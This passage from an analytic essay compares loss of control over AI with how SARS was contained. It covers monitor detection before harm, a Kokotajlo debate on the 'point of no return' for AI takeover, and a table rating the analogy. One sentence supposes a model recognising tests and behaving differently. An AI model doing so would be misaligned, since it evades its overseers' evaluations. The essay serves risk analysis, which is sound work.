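Late detection does not always lead to loss of control. The SARS outbreak began in southern China in November 2002, but the World Health Organization did not learn of it until February 2003. The virus then spread to more than two dozen countries, and there was no vaccine or proven treatment. Health authorities still stopped it by July, after about 8,000 known cases and nearly 800 deaths.

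They could do this largely because people with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill. Suppose R is 3 and officials isolate everyone as soon as symptoms appear. If a tenth of transmission happens before symptoms, R falls to 0.3 and the outbreak dies out. If half does, as may happen with a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, R falls only to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing.

Late discovery therefore mattered less than whether each case gave a visible sign before it did much harm. For AI, the equivalent is how much damage an agent can do before doing something a monitor would flag. Developers could measure this in tests, although a model that recognised that it was being tested might behave differently.

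Known AI incidents have the opposite bias, because a list of them leaves out any that are still hidden.

### Is there really a point of no return?

A reader of Kokotajlo's post on the date of AI takeover objected that a point of no return can be defined only relative to a particular way of intervening. For example, a dropped ball speeds up by about 10 metres a second every second. If a net can stop the ball only while it is moving slower than 20 metres a second, it is too late to use the net after two seconds. With a net that works up to 40 metres a second, it is too late after four.

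The same reader doubted that any single date would be useful for AI, because people lose influence gradually and through many separate events. Kokotajlo replied that his date depends on a group's present influence, so losses in the distant past do not count. This answers the objection that the date is undefined, but a government and a small research group could then correctly give different dates for the same danger.

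Another commenter pointed out that waiting can help, because people may have less influence over AI later but will know more about what they need to do. An intervention in 2026 might be early enough and still fail because nobody yet understood the systems it was meant to control. The best time to act therefore depends on how quickly knowledge improves as well as how quickly options disappear.

### How far each feature carries over

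The confidence ratings are judgements about the evidence, not probabilities of disaster.

| Feature | Does it carry over to AI? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that compounds | Possibly, if AI speeds up AI research enough; nobody has shown it for loss of control | Low |
| Signs that arrive late | Yes in several incidents of 2026, but better monitoring could have shortened the delay | High |
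| Slow response | Often for governments; developers can pause their own work within days | Medium |
| Harm that persists after the cause stops | Yes for models that anyone can download | High |
| Permanent loss | Unproven for control over AI as a whole | Low |
| Incentives to overlook losses | Yes, because of investment and competition | High |
| Sudden shifts in behaviour | Partly, since copies of a model may fail together | Low |
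| Past cases to learn from | Mostly not, as there are only near misses | High |
| An opponent that can plan | Missing from most of the older cases, so they may understate this danger | Medium |
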